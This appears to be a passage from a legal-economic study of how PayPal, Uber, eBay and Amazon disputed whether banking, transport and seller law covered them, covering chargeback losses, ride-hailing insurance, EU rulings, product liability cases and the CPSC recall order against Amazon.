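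The FDIC declined to decide whether PayPal was taking deposits, because PayPal was not a bank under the federal statute. This was narrower than a ruling that PayPal was not engaged in banking. States have their own definitions of banking, and PayPal acknowledged to investors that a state could still conclude it was taking deposits.

The public got a simpler account of the FDIC's letter. PayPal released an excerpt in which the agency concluded that "PayPal does not physically handle or hold funds", and the Associated Press reported that the company was now less likely to have trouble with state regulators. Peter Thiel, the chief executive, called the letter "a very important milestone". American Banker's *FDIC Covers Some PayPal Deposits* was more careful, noting that the agency had not directly addressed the deposit question. It also quoted a lawyer, Jerome Walker, who wrongly predicted that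 PayPal would face the same regulations as any retail bank.

The excerpt did not resolve New York's objection either. Banks held the money, but PayPal chose the banks and kept the record of who owned what. A customer could still leave $100 in his PayPal account and spend it later, which New York had called illegal banking.

### Who paid for a disputed $100

While the states considered these questions, other rules already determined who paid when a transaction went wrong. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, requires companies to investigate reported errors by fixed deadlines and limits customers' losses from transfers they did not authorize. PayPal accepted that the rule applied to it. In March 2002 customers filed a class action, *Fawcett v. PayPal*, alleging that the company failed to investigate errors in good faith or to provisionally return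 disputed money within ten business days. PayPal denied the claims.

Credit card payments, which made up about half of PayPal's volume in 2001, were also subject to the card networks' rules. When a cardholder disputes a charge, the bank that issued the card can reverse the payment, which is called a chargeback. That bank recovers the money from the merchant's bank, which recovers it from the merchant. PayPal accepted cards on behalf of its sellers, so the networks treated it as the merchant.

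Suppose that in December 2001 a buyer wins an auction for a $100 camera and pays through PayPal with a Visa card. The seller receives less than $1,000 a month through PayPal, so he pays its standard rate.

1. **Payment.** PayPal charges the card and credits the seller within seconds. It deducts a fee of 2.9% plus 30 cents, so he receives $96.80.
2. **Card costs.** Processing and bank fees cost PayPal about $2.05, based on its average of 1.9% plus 15 cents. It has $1.15 left.
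3. **Fraud.** The seller withdraws his money and never sends the camera.
4. **Chargeback.** The buyer complains to the bank that issued his card, which returns his $100. That bank recovers the money from First Union, the bank that handles Visa payments for PayPal, and First Union recovers it from PayPal.
5. **Recovery.** PayPal tries to collect from the seller. If he has disappeared and nobody refunds the card fees, PayPal has lost $98.85, and needs the margin on 86 honest payments of the same size to make it up.

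PayPal bore this loss because its contracts made it responsible for every chargeback unless it had the cardholder's physical signature, which is impractical online. The contracts worked as an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses. PayPal's banks also protected themselves against the risk that it could not pay. Chase, which processed its card payments until December 2001, held back about $12 million of PayPal's money and had another $3 million pledged as security, which PayPal thought was excessive. In turn, PayPal usually withheld 10% to 15% of payments to merchants it considered risky, such as gambling sites.

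The outcome depended on how the buyer had paid.

| Payment | What went wrong | Who bears the loss if the wrongdoer disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | The camera never arrives | PayPal |
| Credit card | A thief used the card | PayPal |
| Bank account | A thief used the buyer's PayPal account | PayPal, apart from the limited share that Regulation E leaves with the buyer |
| Bank account | The camera never arrives | The buyer, unless PayPal chooses to help |

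Regulation E's limit on liability for unauthorized transfers does not help the buyer in the last row, because he authorized the payment. Banks and payment apps later faced disputes over the same gap in protection when scammers tricked customers into sending money.

PayPal was probably the least-cost avoider for much of this fraud. It could see patterns across millions of accounts, and it built software to detect suspicious ones. The amount it set aside for transaction losses fell from about 0.9% of payment volume in 2000 to 0.4% in 2001. Better detection may explain part of the fall, but customers also paid by card less often, which reduced PayPal's exposure to chargebacks.

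PayPal restricted accounts that it thought were risky, and in February 2002 customers sued over money they could not reach. PayPal defended the restrictions as an important part of its risk management. Like the delivery company that dropped 100 couriers to avoid eight accidents, it had an incentive to be too cautious, because wrongly freezing an account harmed the customer more than it harmed PayPal.

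The card networks had more power over PayPal than state regulators did. In late 2000 MasterCard threatened to cut PayPal off unless it changed its practices immediately. In January 2002 Visa fined PayPal's processor $30,000 over three unresolved violations, and the processor passed the whole fine on to PayPal. PayPal changed its practices or proposed changes each time, but it argued with New York for at least 20 months. It couldn't easily argue that the networks' rules did not apply, because a network could stop accepting its payments. By about 2003, a Wells Fargo executive said that PayPal fully complied with the rules, according to American Banker.

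### Licenses everywhere, then a bank

On September 24, 2002, California licensed PayPal as a money transmitter, according to the California Department of Financial Institutions. California required a license only for sending money abroad, and PayPal had suspended some international payments while it waited for approval. In 2005 it paid the department $225,000 to settle allegations of unapproved receipts and incomplete reporting. These were ordinary compliance problems for a licensed company, unrelated to whether PayPal was a bank.

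PayPal eventually obtained licenses wherever it needed state approval, which Muller described as dealing with "48 different states". He said federal requirements, especially those against money laundering, cost the company more. By then PayPal was lobbying to make California's licensing law easier to comply with, which would also help new startups.

PayPal's history supports the two-stage claim better than the history of online hosts does, since PayPal stopped denying that it needed licenses. Its argument that it was not a bank also partly succeeded, because it ended up under money transmitter law, which is lighter than banking law. But the allocation of losses came before coverage was settled, since card contracts had made PayPal pay for its sellers' fraud long before most states licensed it.

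On December 15, 2025, PayPal asked the FDIC and Utah's regulator to approve PayPal Bank, an industrial loan company, which is a type of state-chartered bank that a commercial company can own (PayPal 2025). The bank would lend to small businesses, offer interest-bearing savings accounts and seek direct membership in the card networks. In 2002 PayPal could not join the networks because it was not a bank, and it had just given up interest on customers' money to avoid looking like one.

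Existing banks have a different objection from New York's. In February 2026, two banking trade groups asked the FDIC to refuse insurance to any industrial loan company, according to ICBA's *Joint Letter Opposing Paypal’s Application for Deposit Insurance* (2026). They argued that industrial loan charters let a commercial company own an insured bank without the federal supervision that other bank owners face.

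NAIB's *New Bank Applications and Approvals*, an industrial banking association's list, showed the application as still pending at the end of February 2026. By July 1, the Utah Department of Financial Institutions (2026) had announced approvals for Ford, General Motors, Edward Jones and Stellantis, but not for PayPal. Waiting times vary widely. Edward Jones received FDIC approval in less than 11 months, while the lender OneMain, which applied in March 2025, announced its approval only in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OneMain Financial Gets FDIC Approval to Launch a Bank* (2026).

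## 2010–2017: Uber says it is a technology company

Regulators questioned whether Uber was a taxi company a decade after they questioned whether PayPal was a bank. Uber opened in San Francisco in June 2010 as UberCab, an iPhone app for summoning a limousine or town car. Customers saw nearby drivers on a map, pressed a button and paid through the app. In October, the city's transport agency and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses limousines, sent cease-and-desist letters. According to VentureBeat, their main objections were that the company had no carrier permit, charged by the mile instead of a flat or hourly rate, and collected a fee at all.

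San Francisco also complained that the name UberCab advertised a cab company. Co-founder Travis Kalanick later wrote on Uber's blog that the company became Uber within 24 hours. The service kept running. Ryan Graves, then the chief executive, told VentureBeat that Uber was not a limousine company and was just "facilitating a connection" between drivers and passengers. In a statement reprinted in Reason's *The Ghost of Harry Chapin Haunts UberCab*, the company said that it complied with the regulations, but that they had not been written with its technology in mind.

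### What taxi law required

Cities in California licensed taxis, which could pick up anyone who hailed them on the street. The state licensed limousines and other "charter-party carriers", which could carry only passengers who had arranged the ride beforehand. In most American cities, taxi owners needed a permit, often one of a limited number, and charged fares set by a fixed formula. San Francisco also had rules on drug tests, driver training and the age of the taxi. Limousine operators needed a state permit, a written record of each trip and, for a small vehicle, $750,000 of insurance.

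All these duties applied to whoever carried passengers for money. State law defined a charter-party carrier as "every person engaged in the transportation of persons by motor vehicle for compensation". If Uber only passed messages between a passenger and a driver, then only the driver was engaged in transportation. Uber would need no permit or insurance of its own, and no city could set its fares.

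Uber's argument that it was a technology company was reasonable in 2010, because its drivers already held state limousine licenses and a permit holder was responsible for each ride. The argument became much weaker when Lyft, SideCar and Uber's cheaper service, UberX, signed up people who drove their own cars. If the app company was not a carrier and the driver had no limousine license, nobody had a carrier's duties.

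### California creates a new class of company

In November 2012 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) issued citations of $20,000 each to Uber, Lyft and SideCar for operating illegally, according to a CPUC press release (2012). It then settled with all three, letting them operate while it wrote new rules, provided they carried at least $1 million of insurance per incident. It issued the rules in September 2013 in its *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013).

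Uber argued that the commission had no power over it. California had recently barred the commission from regulating services delivered over the internet, and federal law treated "information services" more lightly than telephone companies. The commission answered that it was regulating the ride, not the app. It said Uber "performs essentially the same function as a limousine or shuttle company dispatch office", and that booking by smartphone did not change the kind of service being provided.

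Uber also compared itself to Google, which had not become an energy utility by releasing PowerMeter, a tool that showed people their electricity use. The commission replied that Google took no money from those people, whereas Uber collected the fare, kept a share and passed on the rest. It conceded that the comparison might have worked if Uber had only shown customers a map of available cars. Less convincingly, the commission argued that Uber should be responsible for its drivers because Google had paid $500 million to settle claims over illegal drug advertisements. That settlement concerned advertisements Google had itself accepted, so it doesn't show that a company should answer for every driver's carelessness.

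Lyft and SideCar argued instead that the rules did not cover them because their passengers' payments were voluntary. The commission relied on a 1965 case about a skating rink that wanted to give customers rides there. Even a free ride counted as transportation "for compensation" if the business gained from it.

So the companies lost on coverage. However, the commission did not put them under the existing taxi or limousine rules. It created a new class, the transportation network company, for businesses that use an app to connect passengers with drivers in their own cars. Such a company had to:

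- hold a state permit and pay the commission a third of one percent of its California revenue from these rides
- carry at least $1 million of liability insurance per incident, whatever insurance the driver had
- run criminal background checks on drivers and check their driving records every quarter
- train drivers, and suspend any driver reported for drink or drugs while it investigated
- make sure each car passed a 19-point inspection every year
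- show passengers a photograph of the driver and the car, and mark the car so that people could recognize it
- refuse street hails
- report each year on accidents, rides that drivers declined and requests for wheelchair-accessible cars

The insurance requirement was higher than the one for small limousines and matched San Francisco's rule for taxis. But the list did not include limits on the number of cars or control of fares, the two parts of taxi law that would have hurt Uber most. The commission also decided that a ride requested through the app counted as arranged beforehand, even if the car came minutes later. Washington State required a minimum wait of 15 minutes, and an association of taxi regulators had proposed 30.

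San Francisco's transport agency saw no reason to hold the newcomers to lower standards than other carriers, and a taxi trade group called the approach deregulation. The commission denied that it was deregulating, but the new class suited the companies' business model. The rules even forbade a transportation network company to own the cars. The commission declined to say whether drivers were employees, a question that later went to the courts and to California's voters.

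Uber's *CPUC Proposed Decision Paves Path Forward* (2013) welcomed the draft rules that July, saying that the company's limousine business could "continue without change" and that UberX already had the safeguards the commission wanted. Less than three weeks later, Uber sent the commission the PowerMeter argument. In January 2016 the commission found Uber's subsidiary Rasier-CA, which had a permit by then, in contempt for failing to comply with the 2013 decision (CPUC, *Modified Presiding Officer's Decision Finding Rasier-CA, LLC, in Contempt*, 2016).

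### The death of Sofia Liu and the insurance gap

The 2013 rules required $1 million of insurance while drivers were "providing TNC services", but did not specify when that was. On December 31, 2013, an UberX driver with no passenger hit a family in a San Francisco crosswalk, killing six-year-old Sofia Liu and injuring her mother and brother. The family said the driver was logged in to the app and waiting for a request, while Uber said he was not providing services on its system at the time.

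The driver's own insurance might not pay. Six large insurers had told the commission, through their trade association, that a standard personal policy excludes claims involving cars used to carry passengers for a charge. A personal insurer could therefore say that the driver was working while Uber said that he was not. The commission had similarly warned in September 2013 that a limousine's insurer might refuse to pay a claim from an Uber trip, and that Uber would then probably reply that it was only an app.

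Uber settled with the Liu family in 2015, so no court decided whether it was liable. By then the legislature had passed Assembly Bill 2293, which took effect on July 1, 2015. Insurance Journal's *New Insurance Rules for California Ridesharing in Effect Today* (2015) describes the three periods into which the industry divides a driver's work. In period one, the app is open and the driver is waiting for a match. Period two runs from accepting a match to picking up the passenger, and period three lasts until the passenger gets out. The amounts below come from the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2293* (2014).

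| Period | Who paid at the time of the crash | Minimum coverage from July 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| One: waiting for a match | Disputed between the company and the driver's insurer; possibly only the driver | $50,000 per person, $100,000 per incident and $30,000 for property, plus a further $200,000 that the company must carry |
| Two: on the way to the passenger | The company's $1 million policy | $1 million |
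| Three: passenger in the car | The company's $1 million policy | $1 million, plus $1 million in case an uninsured or underinsured driver causes the crash |

Suppose a driver waiting for a match injures a pedestrian, causing her $300,000 in losses. Under the old arrangement, a driver with the legal minimum of personal insurance had $15,000 of cover for her injuries, and perhaps none if the insurer refused the claim. Under the new one, she could collect $250,000 from insurance. If the driver had accepted a request just before the crash, insurance could have covered the full $300,000.

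The pedestrian's injury is the same in both cases, so the lower figure for period one needs another justification. A waiting driver may be running an errand or have a competitor's app open too, and the company is earning nothing from him. But a driver waiting for work has a reason to keep glancing at his phone, and the company designs what he sees there.

The bill also settled which insurer had to pay. A driver's personal policy no longer applied while he was logged in, unless it expressly covered ride-hailing. The ride-hailing policy had to pay without waiting for a personal insurer to deny the claim. A driver could buy the required insurance himself, but the company had to verify it and had to pay from the first dollar if it lapsed. The law did not cap what an injured person could win from the company in court.

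This dispute was mainly between insurers and app companies over how to allocate risk. Two insurance trade associations sponsored the bill, according to the California Legislature's *Transportation network companies* (2014), an analysis for the state Senate. Uber and Lyft opposed it until the last week of August 2014. On August 26 an amendment cut the extra coverage companies would have to carry in period one from $500,000 to $200,000, and the next day Uber and Lyft agreed to the bill, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber, Lyft, Legislature Give Nod to California Rideshare Bill* (2014). Uber was negotiating how much insurance to carry about a year after it had told the commission that it was not a transportation company.

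### Regulatory entrepreneurship

San Francisco and California both ordered Uber to stop in 2010, but within three years the state had written rules that let it grow. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) explains results like this as the product of a business strategy. A regulatory entrepreneur plans from the start to change the law, whereas most companies lobby to protect a business that is already legal. Uber used all three of the tactics the article describes.

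Uber operated in a legal gray area. Austin Geidt, who ran its expansion into new cities, summed up her attitude as "Ask for forgiveness" in *Uber*, an oral history by early employees (Lashinsky, 2015). In January 2012, the taxi commissioner in Washington, D.C. ordered an Uber ride, impounded the car and gave the driver $2,000 in tickets. Rachel Holt, who ran Uber there, spent the rest of the day calling drivers and promising to pay any tickets they received. More drivers worked that evening than ever before.

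Uber also tried to grow too big to ban. By June 2015 it was in 311 cities in 58 countries. A service is harder to ban once it has grown from something few people have tried into something that voters use every week and many drivers depend on for income.

Finally, Uber mobilized its users. In a 2016 draft of the article, Barry and Pollman describe its fight with New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, over his 2015 proposal to cap its growth. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to the app that showed a 25-minute wait for every car and led users to a petition. It also offered free rides to a protest at City Hall, and City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days. The city dropped the plan in July 2015. Unlike the online hosts of the 1990s, Uber faced organized opponents, the taxi owners, and its app let it organize customers against them.

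Benjamin Edelman and Damien Geradin's *Efficiencies and Regulatory Shortcuts* (2016) gives two reasons why platforms such as Uber and Airbnb can undercut older businesses. Their software matches buyers and sellers cheaply and puts idle cars and rooms to use, which is a real gain in efficiency. They also skip requirements that their competitors have to meet, so their popularity does not settle whether the old rules were bad.

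In an example with invented numbers, a taxi ride costs $20, including $2 for commercial insurance. An app cuts $3 from the cost by reducing the time drivers spend empty, and its drivers also skip the insurance, so the ride costs $15. Passengers save $5, but pedestrians bear the risk that the insurance used to cover. If the law makes the app company insure its drivers, the ride costs $17, which is still cheaper than the taxi. California's insurance rules worked roughly this way. Limits on the number of taxis are harder to classify, since they protect permit holders' income but may also reduce traffic. San Francisco's taxi drivers' union predicted that professional drivers would move to the apps because operating costs were lower, and that safety and service would suffer. Either the reduction in empty time or the missing insurance could cause that move.

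Pollman and Barry note that the strategy works best against state and local laws, and in politics rather than in court. In Barcelona, Uber had to defend itself in court.

### *Elite Taxi* and the decisive-influence test

Elite Taxi, an association of Barcelona taxi drivers, sued Uber for unfair competition in October 2014 because neither Uber nor its nonprofessional drivers, who used their own cars, had the licenses that local rules required. The Spanish judge asked the EU's highest court whether Uber provided a transport service, an "information society service" or a combination of the two. An information society service is one that a company normally provides for pay, at a distance, electronically and at a customer's request.

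How far EU countries could regulate Uber depended largely on whether the law treated it as a technology company or a transport company. The EU's 2000 directive on electronic commerce, which also protects online hosts, limits the restrictions one member state can place on an information society service based in another. Uber ran its European business from the Netherlands. If its service qualified as an information society service, Spain and every other member state would have needed a special justification to demand a license. If it was a transport service, each country could regulate it much as it regulated taxis.

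The judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Asociación Profesional Élite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain SL* (2017), began by accepting much of Uber's argument. Connecting a driver and a passenger by app is in principle separate from driving, and taken alone it meets the definition of an information society service. But the judges found that Uber did more than connect people, for two reasons:

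1. **Uber created the supply.** Without the app, these drivers would not have been led to offer rides, and passengers would not have used them.
2. **Uber had "decisive influence" over the conditions of the ride.** It set at least the maximum fare, collected the money before paying the driver, and exercised some control over the quality of the cars and the conduct of the drivers, whom it could exclude.

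The app was an integral part of a larger service whose main component was transport. The whole service fell outside the electronic commerce directive, and member states were free to regulate it.

Largely the same facts had persuaded the California commission, which also stressed that Uber handled the fare. Removing dangerous drivers counted as evidence that Uber controlled the ride, just as deleting offensive posts had counted against Prodigy. Katz (2015), in *Regulating the Sharing Economy*, places platforms on a spectrum from passive message boards to companies that provide the service themselves, depending on how much they control each transaction. A platform that wants to stay near the message-board end has a reason to supervise less. California limited that option by requiring companies to screen their drivers.

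Two years later Airbnb won under the same test. A French association of hotels and other lodging businesses complained that Airbnb was acting as an estate agent without the professional license French law required. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, *France cannot require Airbnb to hold an estate agent's professional licence* (2019), explains why the court classified Airbnb as an information society service.

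| | Uber | Airbnb |
|---|---|---|
| Would the service exist without the platform? | These drivers would not have offered rides | Hosts and guests had other ways to find each other, some of them old |
| Who sets the price? | Uber sets at least the maximum fare | Nothing showed that Airbnb sets or caps rents; it offers a tool for estimating them |
| Who chooses the providers? | Uber selects drivers and can exclude them | Nothing showed decisive influence over the choice of hosts or homes |
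| Who handles the payment? | Uber | Airbnb offers payment services |
| Result | Transport service | Information society service |

The row on payment shows that handling the money is not enough. Airbnb handled payments and also offered hosts liability insurance, and the judges treated both as extras to its main business of presenting and finding places to rent. Price was probably the clearest difference between Uber and Airbnb. The difference in supply is less clear, because people also found drivers before Uber existed. It holds only for Uber's non-professional drivers, and Airbnb too had attracted many hosts who had never rented out a room.

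The two rulings settled which laws a country could apply to the platform, not who pays when someone gets hurt. Airbnb's victory was also partly procedural. France could not enforce the license requirement against it because France had not notified the European Commission, as the directive requires. A member state that gave notice could still restrict a service like Airbnb's on limited grounds such as consumer protection, if the measure was proportionate. A member state could require a license from Uber without meeting any of those conditions.

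## 2008–2026: Marketplaces say they are not the seller

An online marketplace has a better claim than Uber to be a mere go-between. *From the Digital to the Physical* (Edelman and Stemler, 2018) compares how much control platforms have over a transaction. On Craigslist, the classified-ad site, sellers set their own prices, buyers choose whom to deal with, and most meet in person. eBay's sellers can also set their own prices and turn away buyers with poor reputations. Uber sets the fare and assigns the driver. So when someone sold a fake bracelet or a dangerous battery on eBay or Amazon, the company could truthfully say that the goods belonged to someone else.

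This defense worked well at first. A California law required dealers in autographed sports memorabilia to give buyers a certificate of authenticity. People who had bought forgeries on eBay sued it under that law, pointing out that eBay took a percentage of each sale, ran a category for sports memorabilia and had allegedly ignored warnings about fakes. McPeak's *Platform Immunity Redefined* describes how a state appeals court ruled in 2002 that eBay was not a dealer, and that Section 230 barred the claims anyway.

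### Counterfeits

Section 230 does not cover intellectual property, so eBay needed another defense when the jeweler Tiffany sued it in 2004 over counterfeit silver jewelry. Tiffany mainly claimed that eBay had contributed to its sellers' trademark infringement. Under a 1982 Supreme Court decision about drug makers, a company is liable for this if it keeps supplying its product to someone it knows or has reason to know is infringing. Tiffany argued that eBay had reason to know because Tiffany had told it many of the items were fake. The trial court agreed that a significant part of the Tiffany silver on the site was counterfeit.

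eBay still won. According to the trial decision, S.D.N.Y.'s *Tiffany (NJ) Inc. et al v. eBay Inc* (2008), eBay immediately removed the specific listings that Tiffany reported, but refused to screen jewelry listings before they appeared. The Second Circuit (2010) agreed that a generalized awareness of counterfeiting did not oblige eBay to do more. It required "contemporary knowledge of which particular listings are infringing", a phrase quoted in Law360's *The 2nd Circuit Stance on Tiffany v. eBay* (2010). This is close to the rule in the Napster case. The judges added that a company cannot escape by deliberately looking away, but they found that eBay had not done so.

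The ruling left Tiffany with the cost of searching. If a seller lists a fake bracelet, Tiffany has to find and report it, and if he lists another from a new account, Tiffany has to start again. It is unclear which company was the least-cost avoider. Tiffany is better at recognizing a fake from a photograph, while eBay can see which sellers keep returning under new names. The judges did not compare these costs. They thought eBay already had a strong business reason to keep out fakes, which is true when buyers feel cheated but not when they are happy with a cheap copy.

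In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the cosmetics company L'Oréal complained about counterfeits on eBay and about products that it had never meant for sale in Europe. The European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice, decided that eBay was not itself using L'Oréal's trademarks when its customers put them in listings. But eBay could not rely on the EU's safe harbor for hosts if it had played an "active role" that gave it knowledge of, or control over, the listings.

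A marketplace did not take an active role by storing offers, setting its terms of service and charging a fee, but it did if it helped sellers improve the presentation of their offers or promoted those offers. Even a passive host could lose its protection if it knew facts from which a diligent business would have recognized the illegality. eBay had bought search advertisements that led people to listings for both brands. This did not make it liable for its sellers' infringement in the American Tiffany case, but under the European test, promoting particular offers could make it lose the safe harbor.

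### Sales tax

Until 2018, an American state could make a retailer collect sales tax only if the retailer had a physical presence there, such as a shop or warehouse. Buyers legally owed the same tax on goods from out of state, but very few paid it. In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court abandoned the physical presence rule in a 5–4 decision. South Dakota's law applied to any seller with more than $100,000 of sales or at least 200 transactions a year in the state.

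Wayfair was itself the seller of its furniture, so the ruling did not settle who should collect the tax when a small business sold a lamp through Amazon. Many of those businesses were below the thresholds, and states could hardly audit all the others. Legislatures solved the problem with marketplace-facilitator laws, which require a platform to collect the tax if it lists other people's goods and handles the payment. If the lamp costs $100 and the tax is 6%, the platform charges the buyer $106 and sends $6 to the state. The platform must do this whether or not it is considered the seller.

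Washington and a few other states had passed such laws before *Wayfair*. By 2023, when Missouri's took effect, every state with a general sales tax had one. In the meantime, a few courts had to decide the question under older statutes. In January 2020, Louisiana's supreme court ruled for Walmart, holding that its website was not a "dealer" when it handled sales by others. The state's new law took effect that July, so the ruling had little lasting effect.

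This was a coverage denial, and it failed faster than any other in these industries. One reason is that platforms did not have to pay the tax out of their own money. Complying meant running software at a predictable cost, and the largest platforms already had the software. Amazon had been collecting tax on its own sales in every state with a general sales tax since 2017. Platforms could also collect the tax most cheaply, since one system could replace the bookkeeping of thousands of small sellers.

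Politics helped too, because states wanted the revenue and shops that had always charged the tax wanted their online competitors to charge it. Hosts had faced no such organized opponents when they won Section 230. Legislatures also created a new legal category, as the California commission had done with the transportation network company. This category let a platform accept the duty to collect tax without admitting that it was a seller under any other law.

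### Injuries from products

Product liability was a bigger threat because it has no fixed rate. A shop that sells a defective ladder is normally strictly liable for the injuries the ladder causes. Courts justify this partly on the ground that the shop can pressure the manufacturer and spread the cost over its prices, and that the injured person can easily find the shop.

Amazon sells some products itself, but independent businesses, which it calls third-party sellers, sell many others on the same site. These sellers set their own prices. They can ship their own orders or pay for Fulfillment by Amazon, in which Amazon stores, packs and delivers their products. When people sued over these products, Amazon at first argued that Section 230 protected it. McPeak cites trial court rulings from 2011 and 2014 that accepted this defense for mercury-laden vacuum tubes on eBay and hunting equipment on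 Amazon. From 2019, appeals courts began to reject it for defective products, reasoning that the injured person's complaint was about the sale, not the listing. The cases then depended on whether Amazon was a seller under state law.

**Oberdorf.** Heather Oberdorf bought a dog collar on Amazon from a business called The Furry Gang. A few weeks later a metal ring on the collar broke, and the retractable leash sprang back and permanently blinded her in the left eye. Neither she nor Amazon could find The Furry Gang. In 2019 the Third Circuit, applying Pennsylvania law, used four considerations to decide whether Amazon could be strictly liable:

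1. whether Amazon was the only member of the marketing chain that she could sue
2. whether liability would give Amazon an incentive to make products safer
3. whether Amazon was better placed than the buyer to keep defective products out of circulation
4. whether it could spread the cost of injuries through its fees

Two of the three judges thought all four pointed towards liability. They stressed that sellers could communicate with customers only through Amazon, and that Amazon did nothing to make sure that a seller would be available to sue. But the full court vacated the ruling and in June 2020 asked Pennsylvania's supreme court to decide. The parties settled before that court ruled.

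Angela Bolger suffered severe burns when a replacement laptop battery exploded. The seller, Lenoge Technology, was a foreign company that used Fulfillment by Amazon. Amazon stored the battery, took the payment and shipped the order in its own packaging. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable because its role was "pivotal in bringing the product here to the consumer".

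The following year another California appeals court went further. Kisha Loomis had bought a hoverboard for her son from a third-party seller, and it caught fire while charging and burned her. This time the seller had shipped the product and Amazon had never handled it. The court still let her claim go ahead, because Amazon had taken the order and the money and managed communication between the parties. In a separate opinion, Justice John Shepard Wiley relied on the least-cost avoider argument. He thought Amazon was well placed to take cost-effective steps to prevent accidents, and strict liability would encourage it to do so.

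In 2019 the Fourth Circuit ruled that Amazon was not the seller of a defective headlamp bought on its site. A man had given the headlamp to friends, and it set fire to their house. Their insurer, Erie, paid for the damage and sued Amazon. Applying Maryland law, the court used dictionaries and the state's commercial code to define a seller as someone who transfers ownership of a product for a price. Amazon had stored the headlamp, taken the payment and shipped the order, but had never owned it.

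The Texas Supreme Court reached the same result in *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021). A toddler suffered permanent damage to her esophagus after swallowing a battery from a remote control that her family had bought from a third-party seller on Amazon. The court held that, for a product meant for sale, only a business that gives up ownership at some point in the chain of distribution is a seller under the state's product liability law. It read the statute to require this however much control Amazon had.

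| Case | Product | Did Amazon store and ship it? | What the court asked | Could Amazon be strictly liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oberdorf (2019) | Dog collar | No | Would liability serve the four purposes? | Yes, but the full court vacated the ruling |
| Bolger (2020) | Laptop battery | Yes | How large was Amazon's role in the sale? | Yes |
| Loomis (2021) | Hoverboard | No | How large was Amazon's role in the sale? | Yes |
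| Erie (2019) | Headlamp | Yes | Did Amazon transfer ownership? | No |
| McMillan (2021) | Remote control | Yes | Did Amazon give up ownership? | No |

Warehousing does not explain these results. Amazon had handled the product in both cases that it won, but in only one of the three that went against it. Payment does not explain them either, because Amazon took the payment in every case. The courts that ruled against Amazon treated payment as evidence of its role. They gave similar weight to its communication rules, which kept customers from dealing directly with the seller, and to its power to decide how a listing looked. For the other courts, none of these acts mattered unless Amazon owned the product.

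This is why the "not the seller" argument has lasted much longer in injury cases than in tax cases. Each state defines "seller" in its own way, and a loss in California does not bind a court in Texas, so Amazon has no reason to give up an argument that still works in large states.

A marketplace can still face a negligence claim after a court agrees that it is not the seller. McPeak notes that in 2019 the Sixth Circuit agreed that Amazon had not sold a hoverboard that burned down a house, but found that it still had a duty to warn the buyer. The same year, the Eleventh Circuit revived another hoverboard claim because the plaintiff had alleged that Amazon knew, or should have known, about the defect. In negligence claims like these, ownership matters much less than what Amazon knew and did.

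### What Amazon promised

In August 2021, a few months after *Loomis*, Amazon announced that it would pay valid claims of up to $1,000 for injuries or property damage caused by third-party products, without charging the seller. It said such claims made up more than 80% of cases. For larger claims, it might step in if a seller did not respond or rejected a claim Amazon considered valid. It also began enforcing a requirement that sellers with more than $10,000 of sales in a month carry liability insurance.

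The promise covers most claims by number but probably a small share of the harm. If 80 out of 100 injured customers each claim the $1,000 maximum, Amazon pays $80,000. One claim like Oberdorf's could exceed that. The payments were also voluntary, so Amazon could make them and keep arguing in court that it was not liable.

The insurance requirement is more important for serious injuries. Amazon's contracts already made sellers indemnify it, but an indemnity is worth little when the seller has disappeared or has no assets in the United States. With insurance, both Amazon and the injured customer can collect from the insurer. The requirement is an allocation measure, much like the money PayPal held back from risky merchants, and Amazon introduced it without conceding that the law on sellers applied to Amazon.

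### The safety agency's case

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can order a manufacturer, distributor or retailer to recall a dangerous product. In July 2021 it brought a case against Amazon over three kinds of product that other companies sold on its site and that Amazon stored and shipped: faulty carbon monoxide detectors, hair dryers without protection against electrocution, and children's sleepwear that broke flammability rules. In July 2024 the commissioners unanimously decided that Amazon was a distributor of these more than 400,000 products and was legally responsible for recalling them.

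By then Amazon had done much of what a recall involves. According to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), it had blocked sales, destroyed the stock in its warehouses, written to all 376,009 buyers and credited them with the full price. The final order of January 2025 also required Amazon to send new notices, refund anyone who proved they had destroyed or disposed of the product, and report its progress every month for five years, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025). Amazon objected that it would be paying some people twice. But the dispute mattered mostly for future recalls, because a company that is legally a distributor can't choose whether to carry them out.

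Amazon sued the CPSC in federal court in Maryland in March 2025. It mainly argued that it was not a distributor of third-party sellers' products. Under federal law, a "third-party logistics provider", such as a delivery firm, does not become a distributor just by receiving or transporting products. The law defines such a provider as a business that "solely receives, holds, or otherwise transports" a product without taking ownership. Amazon said that this was exactly what it did for third-party sellers, and cited *Erie* in support. It also argued that the CPSC's structure was unconstitutional, partly because the same commissioners had brought the case and decided it.

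Amazon's main argument is weak on the word "solely" because, unlike a warehouse firm, Amazon runs the shop where the customer finds the product, takes her money and controls what the seller may say to her. *Erie* does not help Amazon much either, because federal safety law defines a distributor as someone to whom a product is "delivered or sold" for distribution, so a company can be a distributor without owning the goods. In Amazon's favor, the CPSC had never before treated an online marketplace as a distributor in a mandatory recall case, and its acting chairman had admitted in 2021 that the statute was not perfectly clear on the point.

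On November 24, 2026, the court ruled for the CPSC and dismissed Amazon's complaint. Cedar News' *Amazon Fails to Shut Down Product Safety Agency’s Recall Order* (2026) reported that the order was sealed, so it is not yet clear how the judge interpreted "solely". Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026) reported that Amazon said it was reviewing its options. An appeal would go to the Fourth Circuit, which decided *Erie* but would now be interpreting a federal statute with a different definition.

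The European Union has meanwhile made some online platforms potentially liable for defective products in its revised Product Liability Directive.

### McPeak's test

McPeak proposes replacing the argument over whether platforms count as sellers or publishers with a single principle borrowed from joint enterprise, a form of vicarious liability in which people who pursue a business purpose together are liable for one another's wrongs. A platform would lose its Section 230 immunity for a particular transaction if it and the other party had a common business purpose, a financial interest in the transaction and a shared right to control it. Uber and Amazon could lose their immunity under this test, but Craigslist normally would not. A platform that lost immunity for a ride or a sale would still be immune for a customer's defamatory review.

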